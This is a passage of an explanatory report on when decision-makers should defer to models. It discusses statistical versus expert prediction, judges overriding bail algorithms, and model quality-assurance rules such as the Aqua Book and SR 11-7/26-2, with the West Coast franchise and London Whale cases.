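However, people can slip from exploring with a simulation to predicting with it without ever deciding to. One of the officials suggested another exit, behind the stage. The researchers tried it in the simulation and found it slower than the northwest one, so the team dropped the idea. Ruling out an exit relies on the simulation's prediction just as much as opening one does, even though it felt like exploration. The proposal to use the northwest exit at least went to people who would examine the real stadium.

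## When is it right to defer to a model?

The case for deferring to a model starts with the record of some simple models, which over the past century have usually predicted at least as well as experts. Simulated crowds are much more complex and have hardly any record of predicting real crowds.

### Statistical and expert prediction

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to predict which Illinois prisoners would break parole. He chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did.

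Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets Burgess's results beside those of two prison psychiatrists:

| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's method of adding up points did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. It did so even though Burgess made a prediction for everyone, while the psychiatrists could skip the hard cases by answering "uncertain".

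The psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons like this in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines them based on how earlier cases turned out. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one judged relevance. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better, according to the passage quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

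Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest the two were close, which still favours the rule if it costs less to use. Clinicians' experience made no difference to these results. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which is a reason to doubt impressions formed in interviews.

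### Why a rule is hard to beat

Recht attributes the result to how Meehl set up the contest. The question has only a few possible answers, the clinician and the rule get the same machine-readable facts, and the winner is whichever scores better on average.

Suppose that 100 prisoners look identical on every recorded factor and that 30 of them will reoffend. The Brier score, a common way to mark such predictions, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives all 100 men the same probability p gets an average score of

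0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

If every man in the group gets the same prediction p, the average squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3, the group's actual rate. Now suppose a psychiatrist gives half the men 0.1 and the other half 0.5, based on hunches unrelated to what the men will do. Her predictions still average 0.3, but her error rises to 0.25. She can beat the rule only if her hunches contain information that isn't in the file.

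Sometimes people have good reason to override a model because they know a relevant fact that it leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so 90 per cent is no longer a reasonable estimate.

Recht calls the contest "a rigged game", because a rule built on averages will do well when the scoring also uses averages. That seems too strong. A clinician who reliably noticed exceptions such as a broken leg would also beat the rule on average, and Grove and colleagues' figures suggest that few clinicians do.

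Recht is more convincing about the limits of the result. Rules go out of date as the population changes, and he notes that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. Meehl himself thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. His evidence is therefore little help in deciding whether a minister should defer to a chatbot's ten-page strategy, which has no short list of outcomes to score.

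### Experts working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people who worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in the 2024 analysis, human involvement often lowered performance where the AI was already better than the person.

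*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Physicians with access to an LLM scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those without scored 74 per cent. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so relying on their findings means partly relying on AI. Their benchmark was the better of the person and the AI, picked after seeing the results. That is a harder standard than an institution faces, since a hospital, for example, has to pick beforehand.

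Sometimes the human is more accurate than the model. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a review of 83 studies in which AI models diagnosed about as well as non-expert physicians but were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Those models are now old and the gap may have closed, but a hospital would have to test newer models on its own cases to find out.

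### Overriding a model

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 85 right. An expert reviews the answers and reverses 20 of them. The model was right in 12 of those 20 cases, so she spoils 12 correct answers and repairs 8 wrong ones:

85 − 12 + 8 = 81

Yet she has some skill, since she caught eight of the model's 15 mistakes and 20 reversals chosen at random would have caught about three. But overriding raises accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases reversed, and it was wrong in 40 per cent of the cases she reversed. That threshold is harder to reach with a more accurate model. If the model had made only five mistakes, she could have caught every one and still lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent by reversing 20 answers.

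This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should override the model's "no tumour" whenever she has good reason to think the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 11. She will be wrong more often, but her mistakes will do less harm overall.

Judges can override a model because they weigh mistakes differently, not because they predict better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates these two reasons in a study of bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and often overrode it. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants would be compared with the algorithm releasing the 80 per cent it rated safest.

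On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

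Nobody can see what the detained defendants would have done if freed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate it from the records of more lenient judges. In the bail experiment described earlier, the judge was more accurate than the risk scores. A court that wants to know whether its judges should override risk scores has to study how those judges perform.

When a clinician says that a case is different, Meehl suggested checking how often he was right when he said so before. A court could check a judge's record in this way, at least for defendants the judge freed against the algorithm's advice.

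### Replace one's own reasons, or add to them?

Philosophers debate a similar question about human authorities. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's decision pre-empts the reasons it rests on. Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and rules. If the loser then says that the ruling matters but so does the fact that his grandfather built the fence, he is counting that fact twice, because the arbitrator already considered it in making the ruling.

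*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) recounts how Linda Zagzebski, inspired by Raz, applied the idea to belief. On her preemption view, someone who learns what an authority believes should believe it too, and should let the authority's belief replace all their own reasons on the question. On the total-evidence view, the authority's belief is one reason among others, though perhaps a weighty one.

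The main argument for preemption is that giving weight to one's own opinion can make decisions less accurate than following a better source alone. Suppose a model is right in 85 per cent of cases and an official in 75 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 32 of 100 cases, and the model will be right in about 21 of those. If the official sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent if she always follows the model.

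Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, give a deeper reason for a limited version of preemption. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually has grounds to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and has done so better than she could. She should therefore not count that evidence a second time.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends the total-evidence view for AI systems that are more reliable than their users. He thinks that the usual objections to preemption get worse when the authority is a machine:

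- Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered what they know, when it hasn't.
- AI systems can influence what users see and read, including the information that would reveal a mistake. They also show no hesitation that might put a user on guard.
- A doctor who swaps her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has nothing left to check the verdict against.

He also worries that experts who only pass on verdicts will lose their skills. He thinks users should defer by default to a system that has proved reliable, unless the question lies outside the area where it has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account.

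The rule is sensible, but it is closer to preemption than Lange's label suggests, because when no exception applies, the user defers and her own opinion has no effect. The last exception is easy to abuse, because almost everyone who overrides a model thinks they have information the model lacks. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did have such information, and most of them made worse decisions with it. Loss of skill is a reason for radiologists to practise reading scans without help, but it doesn't justify letting the less accurate opinion decide a current patient's case.

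The two views often recommend the same action. When the official and the model disagree, the model is right about 65 per cent of the time, so weighing all the evidence means siding with the model. But suppose a colleague who is also right 75 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, independently agrees with the official. The chance that the model is right then drops to 39 per cent, and the two of them should overrule it. The official's opinion is therefore worth recording even when it isn't strong enough to overrule the model on its own.

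Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten of their datasets, from fields such as medical diagnosis, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer as advice. The researchers' explanation is that people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. With the invented figures above, the procedure would be right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the model alone.

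But the gain depends on people and AI systems making unrelated errors, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that both may rely on the same literature and data.

So preemption seems right for reasons the model has already used, and the total-evidence view for reasons it has not. Jennifer Lackey reaches a similar position by a different argument in *To preempt or not to preempt*, where she rejects both always adding and always replacing reasons as a general policy. This position is hard to apply in practice because users often can't tell what an AI system has taken into account.

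### The best available model may not be good enough

All of this assumes that the institution knows its model is good. Often it knows only that the model is the best available, and the best available model may still not be good enough for the decision at hand.

In 2009, the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than try to confirm that it is true, since every model is false in some respects. A climate model might be adequate for estimating the planet's average temperature but useless for estimating rainfall in one valley.

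Which model is best also depends on the purpose. For example, one model of a river's height might be off by 10 centimetres on average but by a metre during floods, while another is off by 15 centimetres on average and 30 during floods. The first is better for a barge company and the second for a flood warden. If the town's flood wall has only 20 centimetres to spare, neither is accurate enough for deciding whether to evacuate.

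Thompson and Smith recommend starting with the decision and then asking which models, if any, can inform it. People who start with a model can keep improving it indefinitely, and every new version will be the best so far. They also point out that tests on past data are better at showing that a model is inadequate than at showing that it is adequate.

Even a weak model may contain some information, so an official who has to make a decision has good reason to consult the best one available, but that is not a reason to defer to it. If no model is adequate, she can choose a policy that would work tolerably well under several different assumptions, or one that she can reverse.

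### What would justify deference in a given case

Four conditions would together make a strong case for deferring to a model:

- It has a track record on similar cases. Thirty correct answers in a row are less impressive than they sound, because a model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of managing that. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 cases without a mistake. The record also belongs to one version of the model, so a new version has to earn its own.
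- The conditions behind that record hold in the present case.
- People will notice if the model fails, soon enough to do something about it.
- Someone is answerable for relying on it. This doesn't make today's answer more likely to be right, but it gives somebody a reason to check and gives the people affected somewhere to complain.

Suppose a council decides every winter afternoon whether to grit its roads, and today's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of ice. The council can check several hundred earlier nights to see whether roads froze on about nine in ten of those with that forecast. Tonight is an ordinary cold night, everyone will know by morning whether the forecast was right, and a duty manager signs the order. She should defer to the forecast even if the sky looks clear to her. A road by the river that is always colder than the weather station might be an exception. If the gritting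 driver knows about it, he has a broken-leg reason to depart from the forecast, and the council can check his record too.

The same record gives the council no reason to defer to the model about a particular night next winter.

Suppose a government is thinking of raising the pension age to 69, and its model projects that this would lower public debt in 2056 by 8 per cent of GDP. As with long-range climate projections, the model has no track record over 30 years. The result assumes that employers will want to hire people of 68 and that no later government will reverse the change, and past data can't establish either. If the projection is wrong, the error may not show for decades, if ever, and by then the ministers and the modellers will have retired.

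The government should treat the model's debt figure as one argument among several, but it can reasonably defer to the model's estimate of how many people will turn 69 in 2056, which is much more reliable. Those people were born in 1987, so statisticians can already count them and need to project only deaths and migration, which they have done for many earlier generations.

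## Do quality-assurance rules for models prevent over-reliance?

A council can compare a frost forecast with several hundred earlier nights, but governments and banks also depend on many models that have no such record. Somebody has to check those models before anyone acts on the results. The British civil service wrote rules for this after a botched railway competition, and American bank regulators wrote theirs after a financial crisis in which banks had trusted their models of mortgage risk.

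### The West Coast franchise

In 2012 the UK Department for Transport held a competition for a contract of more than 13 years to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. In August it announced that First had beaten Virgin, which already ran the trains, but in October it cancelled the competition. The department's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of its board, traces the failure to how officials set the size of the loan that a bidder's parent company had to promise.

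A rail franchise company has little money of its own, so its parent may let it fail in a recession. The department wanted this risk to be no more than 4.4 per cent. Its model ran each bid through 500 possible economic futures, so the company could fail in no more than 22 of them. The department told bidders that it would increase the loan until the risk was acceptable.

Officials had built the model for another purpose, to design a scheme for sharing the risk of a recession between the government and the operator. They also made two mistakes with it:

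- The model gave the size of the loan in 2010 prices, but officials read the figures as future cash amounts. This made the loans they considered too small by about half.
- The model assumed that rail revenue responds to economic growth with an elasticity of 1.4, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8. The accountants Ernst & Young, who examined the model for Laidlaw, estimated that with 1.8 the risk of failure could be about 30 per cent at the loans the department requested.

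The senior officials who set the loans in June did not follow the published method. They set First's loan at £190 million, and they asked Virgin for £40 million because they felt a contract of that size should have some loan behind it. In August, however, officials wrote to the minister that the department had calculated First's loan to keep the probability of default at 4.4 per cent. She approved the award to First on the understanding that the amount came from a model, when officials had chosen it by judgement.

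The department's technical advisers had raised concerns at least three times, and its outside lawyers had questioned how officials set the loans. Laidlaw found no record that anyone had audited the model, and concluded that the pressure to finish on time had overridden quality. The government agreed to repay all four bidders' costs, which Out-Law News put at an estimated £40 million.

### The Macpherson review and the Aqua Book

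The heads of the civil service then asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to review the models behind government policy. In his review, published in March 2013, he identified 484 "business-critical" models, according to Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting*. These are roughly the models where an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. According to a summary by BEIS, the former business department, one of his eight recommendations was that departments should publish lists of these models.

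The Treasury published the Aqua Book, a guide to producing and checking analysis, in 2015. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It divides the work between four roles. Suppose a minister is considering free school meals for more children:

- The commissioner, perhaps a policy official, asks what this would cost and accepts the finished analysis as fit for purpose.
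- The analyst builds the model and tests it.
- The assurer reviews those tests, does more if necessary, and reports errors.
- The approver confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. This is one of the book's few absolute requirements, which it marks with the word "shall". Most of its advice uses "should", which means a department must comply or explain why it hasn't.

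The analyst keeps a log of assumptions. If the model assumes that 70 per cent of eligible families will claim the meals, the log entry should describe that assumption, estimate how reliable it is and how much it affects the result, and record who made it, when and why. It should also name the person who signed it off, much as Luo and colleagues want for simulations of people.

Uncertainty comes up at every stage. At the start, the commissioner should explain how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate. If the minister has £500 million to spend, a range of £200 million to £300 million for the cost of the meals matters little, but a range of £400 million to £600 million matters a lot. The analyst then looks for sources of uncertainty, estimates their effect and reports it with the result. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), an actuary who helped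 write the new edition says that explaining uncertainty is often harder than the maths, because too many caveats confuse people and too few mislead them.

The 2025 edition also covers AI, which it usually treats as a "black box", a system whose inner workings people can't easily see or explain. Since nobody can check such a model line by line, users have to rely more on testing its outputs. The book recommends reserving some data for a final test, having subject experts examine the results, and watching for a decline in performance as conditions change from those in the training data. For generative AI, analysts should consider comparing outputs with known correct answers.

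That advice suits a model that sorts benefit claims every day. It is harder to apply to an official who asks a chatbot to summarise 40 consultation responses by lunchtime. The book defines analysis broadly enough to include this, so in theory the official needs an independent assurer, but few officials seem likely to find one.

### Did departments follow the rules?

The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) is the best evidence on compliance. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 17 departments and looked closely at 12 models in four of them. The departments had 962 business-critical models, about twice as many as Macpherson had counted, though part of the increase may be because departments had at least six definitions of the term.

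The auditors found that departments had made progress since 2013, but also that they often broke the rules:

| Expected practice | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Publish a list of business-critical models | 9 of 17 departments had published one since 2013, and 4 had updated theirs since January 2017 |
| Be open about models | 45 of a sample of 75 models had no public information at all, and 4 had published details of their uncertainty |
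| Use independent reviewers | In the Department for Work and Pensions, every second reviewer in the case studies worked in the same team as the analyst |
| Meet the department's own standards before use | Some models had approval without meeting them |

Reviewers' independence seems to matter. Auditors examining one department's accounts found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. Colleagues in the modelling teams had reviewed both calculations and missed the errors. The department corrected them before publishing its accounts, so the outside check worked in this case, although it came very late.

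Departments handled uncertainty less well, generally presenting a single best estimate and basing their plans on it. Modellers told the auditors that they lacked the time and suitable software to do more, and that the people who used their results weren't asking for it. The last reason is the most worrying, because better guidance for analysts won't lead decision-makers, such as finance directors, to ask for a range.

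A range of forecasts can change what an organisation does. During the pandemic, the Department for Work and Pensions estimated how its workload might change in different economic scenarios, and trained groups of staff in advance to move to whichever benefit needed them. A single forecast would have given it less reason to do so.

Nobody was clearly in charge of the rules either. The Treasury had published the Aqua Book but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it, and did not know how far departments were following modelling standards.

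The audit predates the 2025 edition, which says that departments should publish their lists every year and must keep the roles of analyst and assurer separate. Some departments had already improved. The Ministry of Defence (2022), for example, published a revised list that December. But the National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023), a guide for departments' audit committees, still repeated the finding of "significant weaknesses".

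Good quality-assurance procedures do not prevent every error. The Department for Education devised a scheme that other departments use to grade their own quality assurance. In 2023 it made a mistake with pupil numbers and promised schools about £370 million too much for the following year. It then published an independent review of the error.

### SR 11-7

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losing money by acting on a model that is wrong or misused. People in banking call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number.

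Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model examine it critically and can get it changed. This takes competence, incentives to look for faults, and enough influence to be heard. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in the head trader's model is competent but probably lacks the influence to stop him from using it.

SR 11-7 also called for models to be validated by people who neither built nor used them. These validators were to examine a model's theory and data, monitor it in use, and compare its results with actual outcomes. Banks were to keep an inventory of all their models so that they knew which ones needed validation.

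### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In early 2012, its London traders built up positions in credit derivatives, which pay out when companies default. The positions were so large that other traders called one member of the London team the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on these trades.

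One of the limits on the office's risk used value-at-risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at the 95 per cent level means that, according to the model, the loss should exceed $100 million on only one day in 20. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model, and the office's reported risk dropped from $132 million to $66 million, so the traders were back under the limit without selling anything.

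The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. In May the bank replaced the new model with the old one and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying figures by hand from one to another. One formula divided the change in a price by the sum of the old and new prices instead of their average. If a price rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average (105) gives a movement of 9.5 per cent, while dividing by the sum (210) gives 4.8 per cent. The error halves every price movement and makes a portfolio look much less volatile than it is. The task force could not tell how much of the fall in VaR was due to this error, and the designers had expected the new model to give lower figures anyway.

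Nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan had the kind of separate review group that the guidance recommends. The group asked the investment office to automate the spreadsheets but approved the model without waiting, and the office never automated them. The OCC, which had helped write the guidance, did not question a new model that sharply lowered the reported risk of a portfolio already over its limit.

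SR 11-7 did not prevent the error, but a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses either. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers ignored those warnings and might have ignored a correct VaR too. They relied too much on the one reassuring measure and too little on the others.

The subcommittee proposed that banks should have to tell regulators about any new risk model that substantially lowers reported risk, and that regulators should investigate why. This is a good rule because an examiner can apply it without understanding the mathematics, by comparing the risk reported under the old and new models.

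### SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the old ideas. It still recommends effective challenge, validation and monitoring, and it describes inventories as common practice. It also warns about risks that several models share because they use the same data or assumptions. Banks that used the NGFS's damage estimates faced this kind of risk.

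The regulators also relaxed several things:

- They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- They define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, and exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules.
- They put more weight on how rigorous a validation is than on where the validators sit in the organisation.
- They exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

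They also wrote that supervisors will not criticise a bank for not complying. A 2021 rule already stopped examiners from criticising banks merely for departing from guidance, so this is a smaller change than it seems. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or take unsafe risks.

The regulators' main reason for the change is that banks differ. A small bank with one credit-scoring model has less to check than JPMorgan, and the same model can be riskier in one bank than in another. The regulators also cite 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, notes that the OCC told small banks in 2025 that they need not validate every model every year.

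These are sensible reasons for adjusting the effort to the risk. But people are most tempted to set voluntary guidance aside when a bank is in a hurry, which is when the guidance matters most. SR 26-2 allows for a bank sometimes needing a model before anyone has validated it, and recommends limiting the model's use in the meantime. JPMorgan's review group also approved a model before the office had finished the work, and made the office promise to finish later.

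Excluding spreadsheet arithmetic is also risky. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it used statistical theory, although its best-known error was in simple division. But Robodebt's averaging, which did a great deal of harm, was arithmetic under a fixed rule, so a similar method at a bank would probably not count.

The regulators say they left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Aqua Book treats novelty as a reason for more checking, since people have had less chance to find the faults in an untried method. SR 26-2 covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a language model that summarises the same applicant's file for the loan officer, even if the officer gives more weight to the summary.

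Waiting to write detailed rules has some merit. Validators are used to models that turn the same inputs into the same number, and they can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults. A summary has no single right answer, and detailed rules for testing one might be out of date within a year. The regulators still expect banks to control these tools, using their ordinary risk management to decide which controls are appropriate. In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. But a request for information only collects views, and until the agencies write something more specific, each bank has to work out for itself what effective challenge to a chatbot would involve.

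### Changing every input at once

British and American rules both call for modellers to test their assumptions. The most common method is to change one input at a time, keeping the others fixed, and see how much the result changes. This method can make a result look much more certain than it is.

Suppose a cost is the number of people who claim, multiplied by the visits each person makes and the price of a visit. Each input is scaled so that its best estimate is 1, and each could be up to 20 per cent higher or lower.

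| What the modeller changes | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| All three together | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 |

A modeller who changes one input at a time would report that the cost might be 20 per cent higher than expected, when it could be 73 per cent higher.

The extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at their limits together. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in their ranges, 95 per cent of the results lie between about 0.66 and 1.44. That range is still nearly twice as wide as the one from changing one input at a time, and about a third of the results fall outside 0.8 to 1.2.

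Testing one input at a time can also miss a danger. Suppose a street floods only when the river is high and the pump has failed. A modeller who tests a high river with a working pump, then a normal river with a failed pump, finds no flood either time and might conclude that neither input matters.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the uncertain inputs together over many runs. It also shows which inputs are responsible for the spread of results. The usual measure, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

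Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of that input, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Sᵢ is the share of the variance in the results that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. In the example, each input has a share of about 33 per cent, and the remaining 1 per cent or so comes from interactions between them. If the uncertainty in visits and price were only 5 per cent, the number of claimants would account for 89 per cent of the variance, and the department should spend its research money on that.

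In 2019, Andrea Saltelli, who helped to develop these methods, and several colleagues reviewed highly cited papers containing sensitivity analyses. They judged that 42 per cent did not properly explore the possible combinations of inputs.

### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, with epidemic models in the news every day, Saltelli and 21 co-authors published *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* in Nature. They called it a manifesto, and it asks modellers and their audiences to mind five things:

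- The assumptions. Modellers should vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations where they can.
- The hubris. A more complex model can be less useful, because every added part needs inputs that somebody has to estimate.
- The framing. The choice of model reflects the interests and training of the people who chose it.
- The consequences. A precise number can crowd out other explanations, and it can give a decision more authority than it deserves.
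- The unknowns. Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows.

In an earlier essay, Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz gave an example of hubris. American engineers assessed a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada with 286 linked models and thousands of parameters. The time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, so refining most of the other parameters could do little good.

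Modellers can fairly object to the computing time required. A common way of calculating Sobol's measure with 20 inputs needs about 22,000 runs. At ten minutes a run, that takes five months on a single computer. The Department for Education gave the National Audit Office a similar reason for testing only some of its main assumptions about student loans. Modellers can reduce the work, for example by discarding unimportant inputs first or training a fast approximation of the slow model, but someone then has to check the approximation too.

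Another objection is that the ranges are assumptions. Somebody decided that the number of claimants was uncertain by 20 per cent, and a more cautious modeller could have chosen 40. Inputs may also be related. If people make fewer visits when the price rises, a high number of visits is less likely to occur with a high price, and an analysis that treats the two as independent will exaggerate the uncertainty. A minister may reasonably complain that a range from 0.5 to 1.7 doesn't help her set a budget, but that is a reason to plan for several outcomes rather than to give her a narrower range.

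In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues tried the method on CovidSim, the Imperial College model that had influenced British policy in March 2020. (It is a different model from the one behind the figure of 23,000 deaths.) They found that 19 of CovidSim's 940 parameters mattered most, and that the relative uncertainty in the results could be up to three times the relative uncertainty in these parameters. The model also fitted the later data poorly, and they concluded that studying the parameters was not enough because the model's structure and the scenarios were uncertain too.

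The method's main limit is that it can vary only what modellers have put into the model or thought of as an alternative. For example, a global sensitivity analysis of the traffic model described earlier would not have identified opening the school half an hour later as an option.

### Errors of calculation and errors of use

The evidence that quality assurance works comes mostly from individual cases. The auditors measured whether departments followed the rules, and nobody seems to have compared the decisions of institutions that follow them with those of institutions that don't. But the kinds of errors a competent outsider can find are fairly consistent across the cases.

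Calculation errors are the easiest to catch. Ernst & Young found the confusion over prices in the West Coast model within weeks of the cancellation, and the auditors found the £800 million error during an ordinary audit. In both cases, someone outside the team had a reason to recheck the calculation. Rules that require such a check before the decision, and allow time for it, should prevent some expensive mistakes.

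Undocumented assumptions are harder to find, but keeping a log makes people look for them. A log for the Imperial team's lockdown estimate would have had to record which measures the team moved and when. An assurer who read that entry might have asked in 2020 what the statistics regulator had to ask Ferguson years later.

Removing one country at a time from the analysis exposed the faulty data from Uzbekistan. The Aqua Book tells analysts to screen data for outliers, and SR 26-2 advises banks to validate models they obtain from others, but neither mentions this test. It takes little work for an ordinary regression, and an institution that bases a critical decision on such a regression should require it. The NGFS's new scientific committee could run the test once on behalf of every central bank.

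The rules do much less to control how people use a result. Under the Aqua Book, the analyst "shall" describe the limits of the analysis, but the commissioner only "should" understand and apply them. An analyst who fails to mention that a model is unsuitable for setting loans has broken an absolute requirement, while a senior official who hears the warning and uses the model anyway can comply by explaining why. The people with the most power therefore have the weakest duty, though this may be unavoidable because civil servants can't forbid a minister to make a bad decision.

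SR 26-2 recognises that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if someone misuses it. Validators rarely see misuse because they examine the model, not the meeting where people discuss its results. Approval may also encourage over-reliance, since a manager who sees that a model is on the register and has passed validation may stop asking what it was validated for. None of these sources measures how often this happens, but JPMorgan's new VaR model had approval when the traders went back under their limit.

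In the West Coast case, a perfect model would not have protected the minister from the false statement about 4.4 per cent. More knowledge would not have helped either, because the official named as the briefing's author had attended the meeting where the committee set the loans. The Aqua Book now recommends checking both analysts' results and how they communicate them. If such a check had covered the minister's briefing, an independent assurer could have compared the statement with the minutes of one meeting before she signed anything.

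## Can better presentation and human review prevent over-reliance?

The West Coast minister relied on a false statement. A decision-maker can also rely too heavily on an accurate result because she doesn't know how uncertain it is or has no time to question it. Institutions try to prevent this by presenting results more carefully and by asking a person to review a machine's recommendations.

### Incredible certitude

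The economist Charles Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, argued that analysts often express more certainty about a policy than their assumptions can support. He named six ways of doing so:

- Conventional certitude: people agree to treat a figure as accurate although nobody has shown that it is.
- Duelling certitudes: rival analysts publish precise figures that contradict each other, because they started from different assumptions.
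- Conflating science and advocacy: an analyst picks the assumptions that lead to the conclusion he wants.
- Wishful extrapolation: he assumes without good evidence that what happened in one place or period will happen in another.
- Illogical certitude: he draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from his evidence.
- Media overreach: journalists report a finding as more certain than it is.

Manski's main example of the conventional kind is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American bills. In March 2010 it estimated that Barack Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. The reform would spend about $940 billion on insurance coverage over the same period, so if that spending had been 15 per cent higher than estimated, the reform would have increased deficits. The convention is useful because it gives both parties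 the same estimate to argue about, but a range could do that too.

Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, examines the excuses for reporting an estimate without a range of uncertainty. One is that politicians won't accept a range. Manski replies that a government shown only a single figure has no reason to hedge, whereas one that knows it is uncertain can, for example, try two policies in different places and compare the results.

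### Does a range reduce trust?

Another excuse is that people trust a number less once they hear it is uncertain. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that number, while others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant.

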